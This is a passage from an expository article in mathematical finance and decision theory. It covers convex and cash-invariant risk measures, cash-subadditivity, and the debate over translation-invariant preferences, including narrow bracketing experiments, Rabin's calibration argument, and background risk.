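2. Mix them in shares λ and 1 − λ. By assumption, the result is acceptable. It equals λX + (1 − λ)Y plus the sure sum λR(X) + (1 − λ)R(Y).
3. An acceptable position has a requirement of at most zero. By cash invariance, the requirement of λX + (1 − λ)Y is therefore at most λR(X) + (1 − λ)R(Y).

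For example, let X be a debt of 100 that falls due on heads, and Y a bet that pays 100 on heads. Under the entropic measure with a = 0.01, the requirement is 62.01 for X and −37.99 for Y. After adding these amounts, the shifted X pays −37.99 on heads and 62.01 on tails, while the shifted Y pays 62.01 on heads and −37.99 on tails. Half of each shifted position gives a sure 12.01. Half of the original X and half of the original Y always pay 0 together, so their combined requirement is 0, which is below the limit of 12.01.

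Mixing here means holding part of each position. Under expected shortfall, a mix of two acceptable positions is always acceptable, but a coin toss to decide which one to hold may not be. Suppose one position always pays 0, and another pays −10 with probability 1/4 and 10 otherwise. At a level of 50 per cent, both have an expected shortfall of 0 and are acceptable. An independent coin toss between them gives −10 with probability 1/8, 0 with probability 1/2 and 10 with probability 3/8. The worst half of these outcomes averages −2.5, so the capital requirement is 2.5. Under the entropic measure, a toss between two acceptable positions is always acceptable, because its expected utility is the average of theirs.

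Without cash invariance, acceptable mixtures tell us much less. The idea that diversification should not increase risk means that a mixture is never riskier than the riskier of its two parts:

R(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ max{R(X), R(Y)}.

This condition is called quasiconvexity. By the proof above, it is equivalent to convexity for cash-invariant measures. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues showed in *Risk Measures* (2011) that it is weaker for other measures. They concluded that the diversification principle justifies only quasiconvexity when interest rates are uncertain and cash invariance fails.

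To illustrate the difference, suppose we measure the risk of a bet as the negative of its certainty equivalent for the person whose utility has a slope of 2 below 1 and ½ above it.

| Bet on a fair coin | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| 4 on heads, −1 on tails | 0.375 |
| 6 on heads, 1 on tails | 3.5 |
| Half of each: 5 on heads, 0 on tails | 1 |

The mixture is better than the worse bet, so this measure respects diversification here. But convexity would require the mixture to be worth at least 1.94, the average of the other two values. The second bet is the first plus 2, so under cash invariance their values would differ by 2 and the mixture's value would be exactly halfway between theirs.

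### The worst case over many models

A convex risk measure also has a second description, as the worst result over many probability models. A model Q assigns a probability to every state, and E_Q[X] is the expected value of X under those probabilities. With finitely many states, Föllmer and Schied proved that every convex risk measure has the form

C(X) = −R(X) = min over Q of {E_Q[X] + α(Q)},

where α(Q) is a penalty for using the model Q. A high penalty keeps an implausible model from determining the value. We can take α(Q) to be the largest expected loss, calculated with Q, of any acceptable position.

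One half of the proof uses cash invariance directly, to show that X + R(X) is acceptable. Its expected loss under every Q is therefore at most α(Q), so C(X) ≤ E_Q[X] + α(Q) for every Q.

The other half uses convexity. If m is smaller than R(X), then X + m lies outside the acceptance set. This set is convex and includes its boundary, so a straight line (or a plane, if there are more than two states) separates it from X + m. The line gives each state a weight. No weight can be negative, because extra money never makes an acceptable position unacceptable. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives a probability model Q under which X + m has a larger expected loss than any acceptable position, so E_Q[X] + α(Q) is less than −m. Since m can be as close to R(X) as we like, the minimum cannot be above C(X).

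For a coherent measure, every penalty is either zero or infinite, so the measure is the largest expected loss under any model with zero penalty. For expected shortfall at 5 per cent, these are the models that make no state more than 20 times as likely as in the original model. For the single loan, the worst such model raises the probability of default from 4 to 80 per cent, which gives an expected loss of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 5 = 79, as in the table.

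For the entropic measure, the penalty is relative entropy divided by a. Relative entropy measures how far Q is from the original model P. If Q gives state s the probability q(s) and P gives it p(s), it equals

H(Q|P) = Σ q(s)·ln(q(s)/p(s)).

It is zero if the models agree and positive otherwise. The table applies the formula to the coin bet with a = 0.01.

| Probability of the 100 under Q | Expected value | Penalty | Total |
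|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 2.01 | 42.01 |
| 0.269 | 26.89 | 11.09 | 37.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 36.81 | 46.81 |
| 0 | 0 | 69.31 | 69.31 |

The smallest total is the certainty equivalent, 37.99 (to four decimal places, the two parts are 26.8941 and 11.0944). The worst model multiplies the probability of each state by exp(−aX) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The state that pays 100 therefore gets e⁻¹ times the weight of the state that pays nothing.

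The penalty of 11.09 is also the largest expected loss, under the worst model, of any position a man accepts. His expected loss is this large when he pays 37.99 for the coin bet and ends up with 62.01 or −37.99. That position is only just acceptable to him.

As *a* rises, the value falls from the expected value towards the worst outcome, because the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks.

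### When nobody knows the probabilities

The worst-case formula still makes sense when there is no original model. Suppose a coin may be biased, and a person has no idea which way. One ticket pays 100 on heads and another pays 100 on tails, and she finds them equally good. She may prefer to let a fair coin decide which ticket she gets, because her chance of winning is then one half, however biased the first coin is. Economists call this preference uncertainty aversion.

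Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini gave a general theory of such preferences in 2006. In their variational preferences, a person values an option at

min over Q of {E_Q[u(X)] + α(Q)}.

This is the formula for a convex risk measure, applied to utility instead of money. Föllmer and Weber explain that the representation follows from four axioms: uncertainty aversion, weak certainty independence, and forms of monotonicity and continuity. Under weak certainty independence, if a person ranks two options after each is mixed with the same chance of a sure prize, replacing that prize in both mixtures with another sure prize must not change the ranking. The replacement adds the same amount of utility to both options in every state, so the axiom is translation invariance measured in utility. If u is a straight line, the preferences are translation invariant in money too.

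An older theory by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler makes the stronger assumption that the size of the chance doesn't matter either. The formula then uses a coherent measure, and the person considers a fixed set of models without penalties.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed multiplier preferences for economic models that may be wrong. These are variational preferences whose penalty is proportional to relative entropy. With linear utility, they lead to the same choices as exponential utility with known probabilities, so an observer who saw the man value the coin bet at 37.99 could not tell whether he disliked risk or was risk neutral but doubted the coin's odds.

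Regulators also face unreliable models. Shen and colleagues point out that models underestimated losses on mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis, so many companies held too little capital. They propose weakening law invariance so that it applies only to positions that depend on events with well-known probabilities. For example, an insurer with decades of data on house fires but only a short price history for some share could keep the distribution of fire losses fixed and take the worst case over many models of the share price.

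### Cash tomorrow is not cash today

The capital requirement is a sum of money today, but the position pays out later. Discounting can convert later payments into today's money only if the interest rate is known. Suppose one unit of next year's money will turn out to be worth between 0.95 and 1 today, depending on the state, and a cautious regulator uses the less favourable value in every state. Each unit of loss then counts as 1, and each unit of gain as 0.95. A bank that owes a sure 100 next year needs 100 today. If it is also due to receive a sure 100, it needs nothing, so the receipt reduces its requirement by 100. For a bank with no debts, the same receipt reduces the requirement by only 95.

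Subtracting the same sum from two positions can also change their ranking. If the regulator averages over a fair coin, the coin bet and a sure 50 both have a requirement of −47.50, so they are equally good. Subtracting 50 from each turns the coin bet into an even chance of winning or losing 50, with a requirement of 1.25, and the sure 50 into a sure 0, with a requirement of 0. The sure position is now better. If the discount factor were unknown but the same in every state, the regulator would rank positions by expected value, so the subtraction would not change their ranking, though the requirements would still not be cash-invariant.

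Nicole El Karoui and Claudia Ravanelli proposed a weaker axiom in 2009, cash-subadditivity. For every m ≥ 0,

R(X + m) ≥ R(X) − m.

One condition is that an extra unit of money next year lowers today's requirement by at most one unit. The regulator's rule satisfies this condition because it never values a unit next year at more than one unit today. The condition would be hard to justify when interest rates are negative, because a sure unit next year can then be worth more than a unit today.

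*Risk assessment for uncertain cash flows* (2010) shows that the original axiom is a strong assumption. If a convex risk measure is cash-invariant for money paid at a later date, none of its relevant models can include any discounting up to that date.

Without cash invariance, a single acceptance set no longer determines the risk measure. Föllmer and Weber show that a quasiconvex measure corresponds to a family of acceptance sets, one for each level of risk.

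### When the reserve itself can default

A bank might hold its reserve in bonds or shares instead of cash. If one unit of the asset costs S₀ today and pays S₁ later, investing m in it adds (m/S₀)·S₁ to the bank's position.

If we divide all payoffs by the reserve asset's payoff S₁, that asset becomes the new cash. *Beyond cash-additive risk measures* (Farkas, Koch-Medina and Munari, 2012) shows that this change of unit works only if S₁ always stays above some positive amount. Many authors had studied only cash because they expected this to cover every other case. The change of unit fails for a bond that can default, because the bond may pay nothing and we cannot divide by zero. It can also fail for shares, whose payoff can come so close to zero that the divided payoffs become too extreme for the theory to apply.

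A requirement can also be infinite if the reserve asset can default. Suppose a bank owes 100 for certain and holds its reserve in bonds that each pay 1 with probability 98 per cent and otherwise all pay nothing. Under value-at-risk at 5 per cent, 100 bonds are enough. At 1 per cent, no number of bonds is enough, because the bank fails whenever the bonds default, which happens with probability 2 per cent.

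El Karoui and Ravanelli intended cash-subadditivity to cover reserves that can default, as well as uncertain interest rates. Farkas and his co-authors found that cash-subadditivity usually fails for such reserves. For example, suppose the regulator uses value-at-risk at 5 per cent and the reserve is a bond that costs 0.90 and pays 1, or 0.50 if it defaults.

| Probability of default | Requirement if the bank owes 100 | Requirement if it owes 90 | Reduction from an extra 10 |
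|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 10% | 180 | 162 | 18 |

If the chance of default is 2 per cent, the regulator ignores default, and the extra 10 lowers the requirement by less than 10. If the chance is 10 per cent, the bank must hold enough bonds to pay its debt even after a default. Each unit it invests may then return less than a unit, so a sure unit next year replaces more than one unit of capital today. Farkas and colleagues prove that cash-subadditivity always holds if the bank can lose only its interest in a default. For important acceptance rules, it fails unless the chance of losing part of the invested capital is small or zero.

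A bank can also combine several assets. *A new view on risk measures associated with acceptance sets* (Marohn and Tammer, 2021) defines the requirement as the lowest cost of a basket of permitted assets that makes the position acceptable. A wider choice of assets can lower this cost but never raise it. The man with exponential utility who owes 100 on heads needs 62.01 in cash, but if he can buy tickets that pay 1 on heads for 0.50 each, he needs only 50, which buys enough tickets to cover the debt.

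### Recent work without cash invariance

Work on weaker axioms has continued in 2026. *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (2026) considers both convexity and cash invariance too restrictive for many applications. *Cash-subadditive risk measures without quasi-convexity* (2021) had already dropped quasiconvexity as well. According to *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026), keeping only monotonicity and cash-subadditivity allows a wider range of ways to assess risk.

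Usually we add capital m to the payoff X and ask whether the expected utility of X + m reaches a target. *Capturing cash non-additivity and horizon risk via BSDEs and generalized shortfall* (2026) replaces the sum with a general function f(X, m). For example, if capital earns 5 per cent before the position pays out, then f(X, m) = X + 1.05m, and an extra unit in the payoff lowers the capital requirement by 1/1.05, or about 0.95. The risk measure is cash-subadditive if moving money from the future payoff to today's capital never lowers f.

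*Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* identifies what replaces the entropic measure within its class if cash invariance no longer has to hold. Let L be the loss at the final date T. The requirement m at an earlier date t then solves

Φ(t, m) = E[Φ(T, L)],

where the expectation uses the information available at t. The function Φ plays the role of a utility function for losses, and it can change with the date. If it is the same exponential function at every date, the equation gives the entropic measure again. *Time-consistency of cash-subadditive risk measures* (2026) takes up the problem of keeping requirements consistent over time when a measure is only cash-subadditive.

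## Should preferences be translation invariant?

A regulator may give up cash invariance because money today and money next year are not interchangeable. That reason does not apply when a person chooses between sums paid at the same time, but whether her preferences should be translation invariant is still an open question. The strongest argument for translation invariance concerns people who make their decisions one at a time. One argument against it is that richer people should take larger risks. Another is that someone who always refuses small favourable bets may have to refuse absurdly good large ones.

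### Two separate choices that lose money

A person brackets narrowly if she makes each choice separately, and broadly if she compares the total payoffs from all her choices. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) shows that a narrow bracketer whose preferences are not translation invariant can end up with a dominated total, meaning that anybody who likes money would prefer another available total.

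To prove this, take a monotone, secular and law invariant order with X ≻ Y but Y + c ≻ X + c. Let X′ and Y′ be independent copies of X and Y, with the same distributions but depending on separate events.

1. Offer the person a choice between X and Y, and another between Y′ + c and X′ + c. She decides them separately, so she takes X and Y′ + c.
2. Her total is X + Y′ + c. The options she rejected add up to Y + X′ + c. Both totals consist of c, a part distributed like X and an independent part distributed like Y, so they have the same distribution.
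3. Add a small sum ε to each rejected option. Since the order is secular, some bonus would make Y exactly as good as X, and it must be positive because X is strictly better. She still rejects Y with any smaller bonus. The same holds for the second choice.
4. The rejected pair now has the same distribution as her own total plus 2ε, so it dominates what she chose.

The woman with square-root utility and no other money values the coin bet at 25, so she prefers a sure 26. She values a second, independent bet that pays 676 or 576 at 625, so she prefers it to a sure 624. Together, her choices give her 702 or 602 with equal probability. The two options she rejected would have given her 724 or 624, which is 22 more.

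She loses this money because adding 576 to the coin bet lowers her risk premium from 25 to 1. She gives up 24 on average to avoid the first risk, but won't give up 2 to avoid an identical one. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that whenever a shift changes the risk premium by more than some amount, a narrow bracketer can lose that amount over two independent choices. They assume that her preferences are complete and monotone and that certainty equivalents exist, but not that she follows expected utility.

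Suppose a person brackets narrowly to some degree, so she scores her options partly by the expected utility of the total and partly by the expected utility of each choice on its own. Unless her utility function is linear or exponential, some pair of choices leads her to a dominated total, however small the weight she puts on the separate choices.

### The Tversky–Kahneman pair

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked people to make two decisions:

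- a sure gain of $240 (A), or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 (B);
- a sure loss of $750 (C), or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 (D).

Most people chose A and D. The totals show what is wrong with that pair:

| Pair | 25 per cent chance | 75 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain of $240 | loss of $760 |
| B and C | gain of $250 | loss of $750 |

B and C together are worth exactly $10 more.

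Choosing A and D also directly violates translation invariance. Subtracting $1,000 from B gives D, and subtracting $1,000 from A gives a sure loss of $760. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer a sure loss of $760 to D. C, a sure loss of $750, is better still, so she should choose C over D.

In the version with large hypothetical stakes, 73 per cent chose A and D. Ellis and Freeman (2020) report in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that everybody took the better total when Tversky and Kahneman instead offered the two totals as a single choice.

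### How often people choose the dominated pair

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. Some of them played for real money, in pounds, at one hundredth of the original amounts. The experimenters had told them a day earlier that they would receive £22 for taking part, so that losses would feel like losses of their own money. Rabin and Weizsäcker then surveyed a representative sample of Americans, using hypothetical choices. In both studies, some participants saw the two decisions separately, and others chose among the four possible totals.

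| Version of the Tversky–Kahneman pair | Participants | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, real money, separate decisions | 53 | 28% |
| Laboratory, hypothetical, same amounts | 44 | 34% |
| Laboratory, hypothetical, amounts 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
| Laboratory, real money, totals shown | 45 | 0% |
| Survey, hypothetical, separate decisions | 88 | 66% |
| Survey, hypothetical, totals shown | 86 | 6% |

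The difference between real and hypothetical payment at the same small stakes was not statistically significant. Showing the totals made a large difference, which suggests that people who chose A and D had not combined the decisions.

Another pair of decisions in the survey gave a stranger result. In the first, participants could take nothing, or an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600. In the second, they could take a sure loss of $500, or an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Half refused the first gamble and accepted the second, which costs $50 on average compared with doing the reverse. When the survey showed the combined payoffs, 29 per cent still chose that dominated combination. Narrow bracketing cannot explain this, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation.

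They also fitted a statistical model to the survey, assuming that everybody has the same utility function but that some people bracket narrowly and others broadly. The estimated share of narrow bracketers was 89 per cent. Because a common utility function is a strong assumption, they also ran a check without it. Two groups faced the same 16 combinations of choices, presented in different ways. Broad bracketers should choose the same totals however the choices are presented, so any difference between the groups is evidence against broad bracketing. At most 33 per cent of the choices could have come from broad bracketers, whatever mixture of monotone preferences they had.

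The fitted utility function is far enough from exponential that two choices could cost a typical participant about $183. But Rabin and Weizsäcker did not study how often such choices arise outside an experiment or whether anyone profits by arranging them.

These experiments can show that people do not bracket broadly, but they cannot show that people bracket narrowly. Ellis and Freeman designed an experiment that tests both. In one round, subjects made two decisions whose payoffs depended on the same roll of a die:

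| Decision | Asset | Pays per token on 1–3 | Pays per token on 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide 10 tokens | A | $1 | 0 |
| | B | 0 | $1.20 |
| Divide 16 tokens | C | $1 | 0 |
| | D | 0 | $1 |

A broad bracketer never holds both A and D, because moving one token from A to B and one from D to C would leave her payoff on a low roll unchanged and add 20 cents on a high roll. Only 13 of the 99 subjects came within one token of meeting this condition. To test narrow bracketing, the experimenters repeated the first decision by itself in another round. A narrow bracketer should divide the tokens the same way both times, and 76 subjects came within one token of doing so.

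The published version of *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2024) covers this experiment and two others, in which subjects divided money between strangers or bought imaginary fruit. Depending on the experiment, 40 to 43 per cent of subjects were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 per cent with broad bracketing. Many fitted neither exactly. After an adjustment for how much behaviour each model rules out, narrow bracketing best describes 74 per cent of subjects, broad bracketing 13 per cent, and something in between 6 per cent.

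### Choices split between people

An organisation can have the same problem even if each of its members thinks carefully. *Monotone additive statistics* gives the example of a bank where a trader chooses between futures contracts and an administrator chooses an insurance policy for the building. Neither knows what the other is deciding, and the bank receives the sum of the two payoffs.

Suppose the trader has exponential utility with a = 0.01 and the administrator is risk neutral. The trader values a coin bet at 37.99 and takes a sure 39 instead. The administrator values an independent coin bet at 50 and takes it over a sure 49. The bank gets 139 or 39 with equal probability. If both had chosen the other option, the bank would have got 149 or 49. Both employees have translation invariant preferences, but they value the same risk differently.

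Giving both employees the same translation invariant preferences is not enough either. The woman with Yaari's preferences values one coin bet at 40 and two independent ones at 85. Suppose two employees share her preferences:

- The first can have two independent coin bets, worth 85, or one coin bet and a sure 44, worth 84. He takes the two bets.
- The second can have a sure 41, or another independent coin bet, worth 40. She takes the sure 41.

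The bank ends up with two coin bets and 41. The rejected options also add up to two independent coin bets, but with 44.

The theorem in *Monotone additive statistics* identifies the preferences that avoid all such losses. The theorem applies when payoffs are bounded and two people each have a continuous preference order in which extra sure money is always strictly better. Their combined choices from independent decisions are never dominated if and only if both people rank payoffs by the same weighted average of exponential certainty equivalents. These are the orders that ignore independent background risks.

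The two employees can also be one person making two decisions. Rabin and Weizsäcker had left open which preferences outside expected utility protect a narrow bracketer from dominated choices, and the theorem answers that question. It also implies that their argument, if it succeeds, supports a stronger condition than translation invariance, because a narrow bracketer has to ignore independent risks as well as sure sums.

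The man with exponential utility can still make dominated choices. He prefers a sure 38.50 to a ticket that pays 100 if a coin lands heads, and also to one that pays 100 if the same coin lands tails. If he makes these choices separately, he gets 77, while the two tickets together pay 100 for certain. Rabin and Weizsäcker restate a theorem of de Finetti that any narrow bracketer who is not risk neutral can make dominated choices when the gambles are correlated, so a narrow bracketer must be risk neutral to be fully protected. Their own result assumes only the milder mistake of ignoring independent risks, and they consider most of the prospects in a person's life relatively independent.

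### Adding up the payoffs instead

A person who adds up all her payoffs does not need translation invariance. If the woman with square-root utility considers her two decisions together, she has four options:

| Options taken | Certainty equivalent of the total |
|---|---|
| Sure 26 and sure 624 | 650.0 |
| Sure 26 and the bet paying 676 or 576 | 651.0 |
| The bet paying 100 or 0 and sure 624 | 673.1 |
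| Both bets | 674.1 |

She takes both bets. As a narrow bracketer, she would have chosen the second row, which the third row dominates. The difference comes from her bracketing, since her utility function is the same in both cases.

The argument for translation invariance therefore depends on a reason for deciding about risks separately. One reason is that nobody can list every risk she will ever face. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) proves that narrow and broad bracketing always lead to the same choices only when preferences are additive. For independent risks under expected utility, this means linear or exponential utility. Someone with such preferences can decide about her car insurance without thinking about her pension, if the two risks are independent. She needs less effort and information to decide, but she has to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of the preferences themselves.

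Some economists have defended narrow bracketing. If a person cares about gains and losses as news about her future, it can be rational for her to treat risks that resolve at different times separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker reply that this does not justify the choices in their experiments, where both gambles resolved at the same time, and they regard those choices as errors. If they are right, the obvious remedy is to add up the payoffs, at least when both decisions appear on the same page.

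### Arrow's argument about investment

Translation invariant preferences also have a drawback. Arrow argued that absolute risk aversion should fall as people get richer. He reasoned that if it rose, an investor who became richer would put less money into shares, and if it stayed constant, as translation invariance requires, she would put in the same amount however rich she became.

Suppose each unit of money invested in a share gains 0.30 or loses 0.20 with equal probability, and money kept in cash earns nothing. An investor with exponential utility then puts ln(0.30/0.20)/(0.5a) into the share, a formula in which her savings do not appear. With a = 0.01, she invests about as much as an investor with logarithmic utility who owns 100, but the two behave very differently when they are richer:

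| Savings | Invested with exponential utility, a = 0.01 | Invested with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 833 |
| 1,000,000 | 81 | 833,333 |

Few people would advise a millionaire to invest 81. Rabin and Weizsäcker add that economists widely agree that constant absolute risk aversion does not best describe people's choices, and that laboratory evidence suggests risk aversion falls as sums get larger. But they warn that most of those estimates leave out all income from outside the experiment, and so assume narrow bracketing.

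Arrow's argument applies to invariance to wealth, not to invariance to sums added to the options on offer. The investor whose absolute risk aversion is 1 divided by his savings ignores a sum added to all his options, but would put 81 per cent of his savings into the share at every level of wealth.

### From small bets to large ones

A more serious objection concerns the size of the bets. Suppose a man with exponential utility rejects an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, as many people do. His absolute risk aversion a must be at least as high as the value that would make him indifferent, which solves

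½·exp(100a) + ½·exp(−110a) = 1.

The solution is a = 0.000908. If the bet instead loses L or gains G, he can accept only if ½·exp(aL) is less than 1, because exp(−aG) stays above zero however large G is. So L must be less than ln 2/a, which is about 763.

| Possible loss | Smallest gain that could make him accept |
|---|---|
| 100 | 110 |
| 500 | 942 |
| 700 | 2,417 |
| 750 | 4,127 |
| 764 or more | no gain is enough |

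He turns down a bet on a fair coin that would lose him 764 on tails, even if heads would pay a trillion. For someone with 1,000 in savings, this might be extreme caution. Because his preferences are translation invariant, he would also turn it down if he had ten million.

The problem extends beyond exponential utility. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that under expected utility with any concave utility function, even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones. According to Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, someone who rejects the bet of 100 against 110 whenever she owns less than $300,000 must also reject an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million whenever she owns less than $290,000.

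The argument is roughly as follows. If a person with a concave utility function rejects the bet at wealth w, the utility she would gain by winning 110 is no more than the utility she would lose by losing 100. Because the function is concave, the gain in utility is at least 110 times its slope at w + 110, and the loss is at most 100 times its slope at w − 100. The slope must therefore fall by at least one eleventh between these two points, which are 210 apart.

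If she rejects the bet at every level of wealth, the slope falls by at least one eleventh every time she becomes 210 richer. Once she is 21,000 richer, an extra unit of money is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her now. Adding up these shrinking amounts shows that no gain, however large, can be worth more than 2,310 units of money at their current value. The slope also rises with every 210 she loses, so losing 1,680 is as bad for her as losing more than 2,400 units at their current value. She must therefore reject any fair coin flip that could lose her 1,680, however much she could win.

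Gelman (2005) points out that Rabin's key assumption could be called translation invariance, because it requires a person to reject the same small bet over a wide range of wealth. Rabin assumes this for one bet, but under a translation invariant order, any bet rejected at one level of wealth is rejected at every level. Someone with decreasing absolute risk aversion can avoid Rabin's conclusion by accepting the small bet once she is rich enough.

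James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, as described in Schechter (2006), argue that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. A person who applies a utility function to the gains and losses from each bet can reject small bets at every level of wealth without her utility function flattening so quickly. But this person is a narrow bracketer, so she can make dominated choices unless her utility function is linear or exponential. If it is exponential, she avoids dominated choices, but the limit of 763 applies again because exponential utility gives the same answer for income as for wealth.

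### Invariance without expected utility

Translation invariance alone does not lead to these absurd choices. The woman with Yaari's preferences gives the better outcome of a fair coin a weight of 0.4, so she values an even chance of losing L or gaining G at 0.4G − 0.6L. The bet of 100 against 110 is worth −16 to her, and she rejects it whatever she owns. But she accepts any fair coin bet whose gain is more than 1.5 times its loss. She would risk 764 to win 1,150, and 2,000 to win 3,001.

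Her preferences are translation invariant and respect dominance, and she rejects the small bet at every level of wealth, yet her choices about large bets are reasonable. The absurd conclusion follows only if we also assume expected utility, under which a person can be averse to small bets only if her utility function curves sharply. Under Yaari's theory, her risk premium grows only in proportion to the size of the bet.

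She avoids this only if the bet is her sole risk. Suppose her other income is also uncertain, and equally likely to be anything between −500 and 500. She then accepts the bet, because it adds 5 to her expected total and widens the spread of that total only slightly, raising her penalty for spread by 4.1. When she had no other risk, the penalty for the same bet was 21.

*Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, also by Safra and Segal, shows that arguments like Rabin's apply to many theories outside expected utility. Mu and colleagues explain that the result covers risk-averse preferences that are smooth in a certain sense. If a person with such preferences rejects a small favourable bet under every background risk, she must also reject extremely favourable large bets.

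### Small bets and background risk

Mu and colleagues go further and make almost no assumptions about preferences. They show that three statements cannot all be true of a person with a realistic amount of background risk:

- She rejects small bets with a positive expected value.
- She respects first-order stochastic dominance.
- She takes her background risk into account.

Let W be a person's uncertain wealth and X a bet independent of it. If W + X dominates W, a person who respects dominance and considers her total wealth has to accept X. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz showed earlier that if X is favourable, W + X dominates W for some background risk W. The new theorem shows that this holds for every sufficiently large background risk whose density, the curve that describes the probabilities, doesn't fall off too fast on the side of large losses.

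Take a bet that loses 10 or gains 11, and suppose W has a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially on both sides. Far out on the side of losses, the probability G(t) that W is at most t is proportional to exp(t/λ), where λ measures the size of the risk. If she accepts the bet, this probability becomes

½·G(t − 11) + ½·G(t + 10) = G(t) · ½·[exp(−11/λ) + exp(10/λ)].

Accepting makes large losses less likely if the last factor is below 1, which happens when λ is above about 110. At that threshold, the standard deviation of W is about 156. The same factor determines whether a person with exponential utility and absolute risk aversion 1/λ would accept the bet.

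The general theorem also relies on exponential utility. Let r be the fastest proportional rate at which the density of W rises with wealth. Mu and colleagues prove that W + X dominates W if X has a positive expected value and would be accepted by a person with exponential utility and absolute risk aversion r. In the proof, they treat −G(−x) as the utility function of an imaginary person. She accepts X at every level of wealth exactly when W + X weakly dominates W. Her absolute risk aversion never exceeds r, so she accepts every bet that the person with exponential utility accepts.

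The table gives the standard deviation of wealth, in dollars, that is enough to make each even-chance bet dominant. A logistic distribution looks like a bell curve with thicker tails. The figures for the normal distribution assume that wealth averages $100,000 and that the law protects the person from falling below zero.

| Gain / loss | Laplace | Logistic | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 / 10 | 156 | 200 | 3,318 |
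| 110 / 100 | 1,557 | 1,997 | 10,498 |
| 550 / 500 | 7,784 | 9,983 | 23,525 |
| 1,100 / 1,000 | 15,568 | 19,967 | 33,361 |

For comparison, Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index has a standard deviation of about $1,000 after a day and $15,000 after a year. The one-year risk is enough to make the bet of 110 against 100 dominant under all three distributions, and the bet of 550 against 500 dominant under the first two. Yet in a survey of an American bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, 71 per cent rejected a hypothetical version of the larger bet. Those who rejected it must have been ignoring their other risks, unless they were willing to violate dominance.

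Those thresholds work for every preference that respects dominance, so less background risk is enough under particular theories. Mu and colleagues calculate how much is enough under cumulative prospect theory, in which people count losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. With standard parameter values, such a person accepts the bet of 11 against 10 once her wealth has a standard deviation of $43 to $61, depending on the distribution. For 550 against 500, the range is $2,169 to $3,057.

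The theorem has a technical limitation. If W has a worst possible outcome, accepting a bet X that can lose money makes that outcome worse, so W + X cannot dominate W. Somebody who cares only about her worst outcome could then reject every such bet, however unlikely that outcome is. Mu and colleagues find this an implausible reason to refuse a very favourable small bet. The limitation also disappears when the law keeps people's wealth from falling below some level, and the background risk then doesn't need thick tails either.

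Exponential utility is consistent with the theorem. A man with exponential utility who rejects a bet on its own also rejects it alongside any independent risk that leaves his expected utility finite. But whenever the background risk is large enough for the theorem to apply to a bet he rejects, his expected utility is minus infinity whether he accepts or not, so his utility function no longer ranks the two options.

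Someone who brackets narrowly looks at the bet of 11 against 10 by itself and rejects it, without noticing that accepting it would give him a total that dominates the one he keeps. Exponential utility therefore fails to protect a narrow bracketer from dominated choices when his other risks have thick tails.

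## Do people take more risk when they are richer?

Arrow's argument concerned how a sensible investor would behave, but we can observe actual behavior in data on savings and lottery prizes, and in experiments. If a household's preferences are translation invariant, it should hold the same sum of money in risky assets after it becomes richer. In most of the evidence, that sum rises with wealth, often in proportion.

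### Constant sums and constant shares

Suppose a household puts a sum s into a stock fund and the rest of its savings into a safe account. The fund's expected return is 5 percentage points a year above the account's. Its returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so their variance is 0.04. With exponential utility, the investment raises the household's certainty equivalent by

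0.05s − (a/2)·0.04s².

This is largest when s = 0.05/(0.04a), the excess return divided by a times the variance. With a = 0.00001, the household puts 125,000 into the fund, however much it has saved.

The table compares this household with one whose relative risk aversion is constant at 2. By a standard approximation, the second household invests a fixed fraction of its savings, 0.05/(2 × 0.04) = 62.5 per cent.

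| Savings | Constant absolute risk aversion | Constant relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 125,000 (62.5%) | 125,000 (62.5%) |
| 2,000,000 | 125,000 (6.25%) | 1,250,000 (62.5%) |

Under any translation invariant order, not only exponential utility, the household puts the same sum into the fund at every level of wealth, as long as it can afford it, because safe savings add the same amount to every option. The condition matters for the woman with Yaari's preferences, which are also scale invariant. If she likes the fund at all, she puts everything she owns into it. Her risky share, the fraction of her savings in risky assets, is 100 per cent whether she is rich or poor, so a constant risky share refutes translation invariance only if it is below 100 per cent.

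Most studies report the elasticity of the risky share, which is the percentage change in that share when wealth rises by 1 per cent. Translation invariance requires an elasticity of −1, because the sum held in risky assets stays fixed as wealth grows. Constant relative risk aversion requires an elasticity of 0. Economists who find an elasticity near zero often conclude that risk aversion is constant, meaning relative risk aversion, but this finding is evidence against translation invariance.

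### What households do with their savings

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2006), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, used a long-running survey to follow American households between 1984 and 2003. They compared the savings of households that owned stocks at both of two interviews, held two or five years apart. In the earlier years of the survey, a household whose liquid wealth grew by 10 per cent would typically have reduced the share of that wealth it held in risky assets from 50 to 49.87 per cent. To keep the same sum in risky assets, it would have had to reduce the share to 45.5 per cent. The version published in 2008 also concludes that changes in wealth do not affect the risky share.

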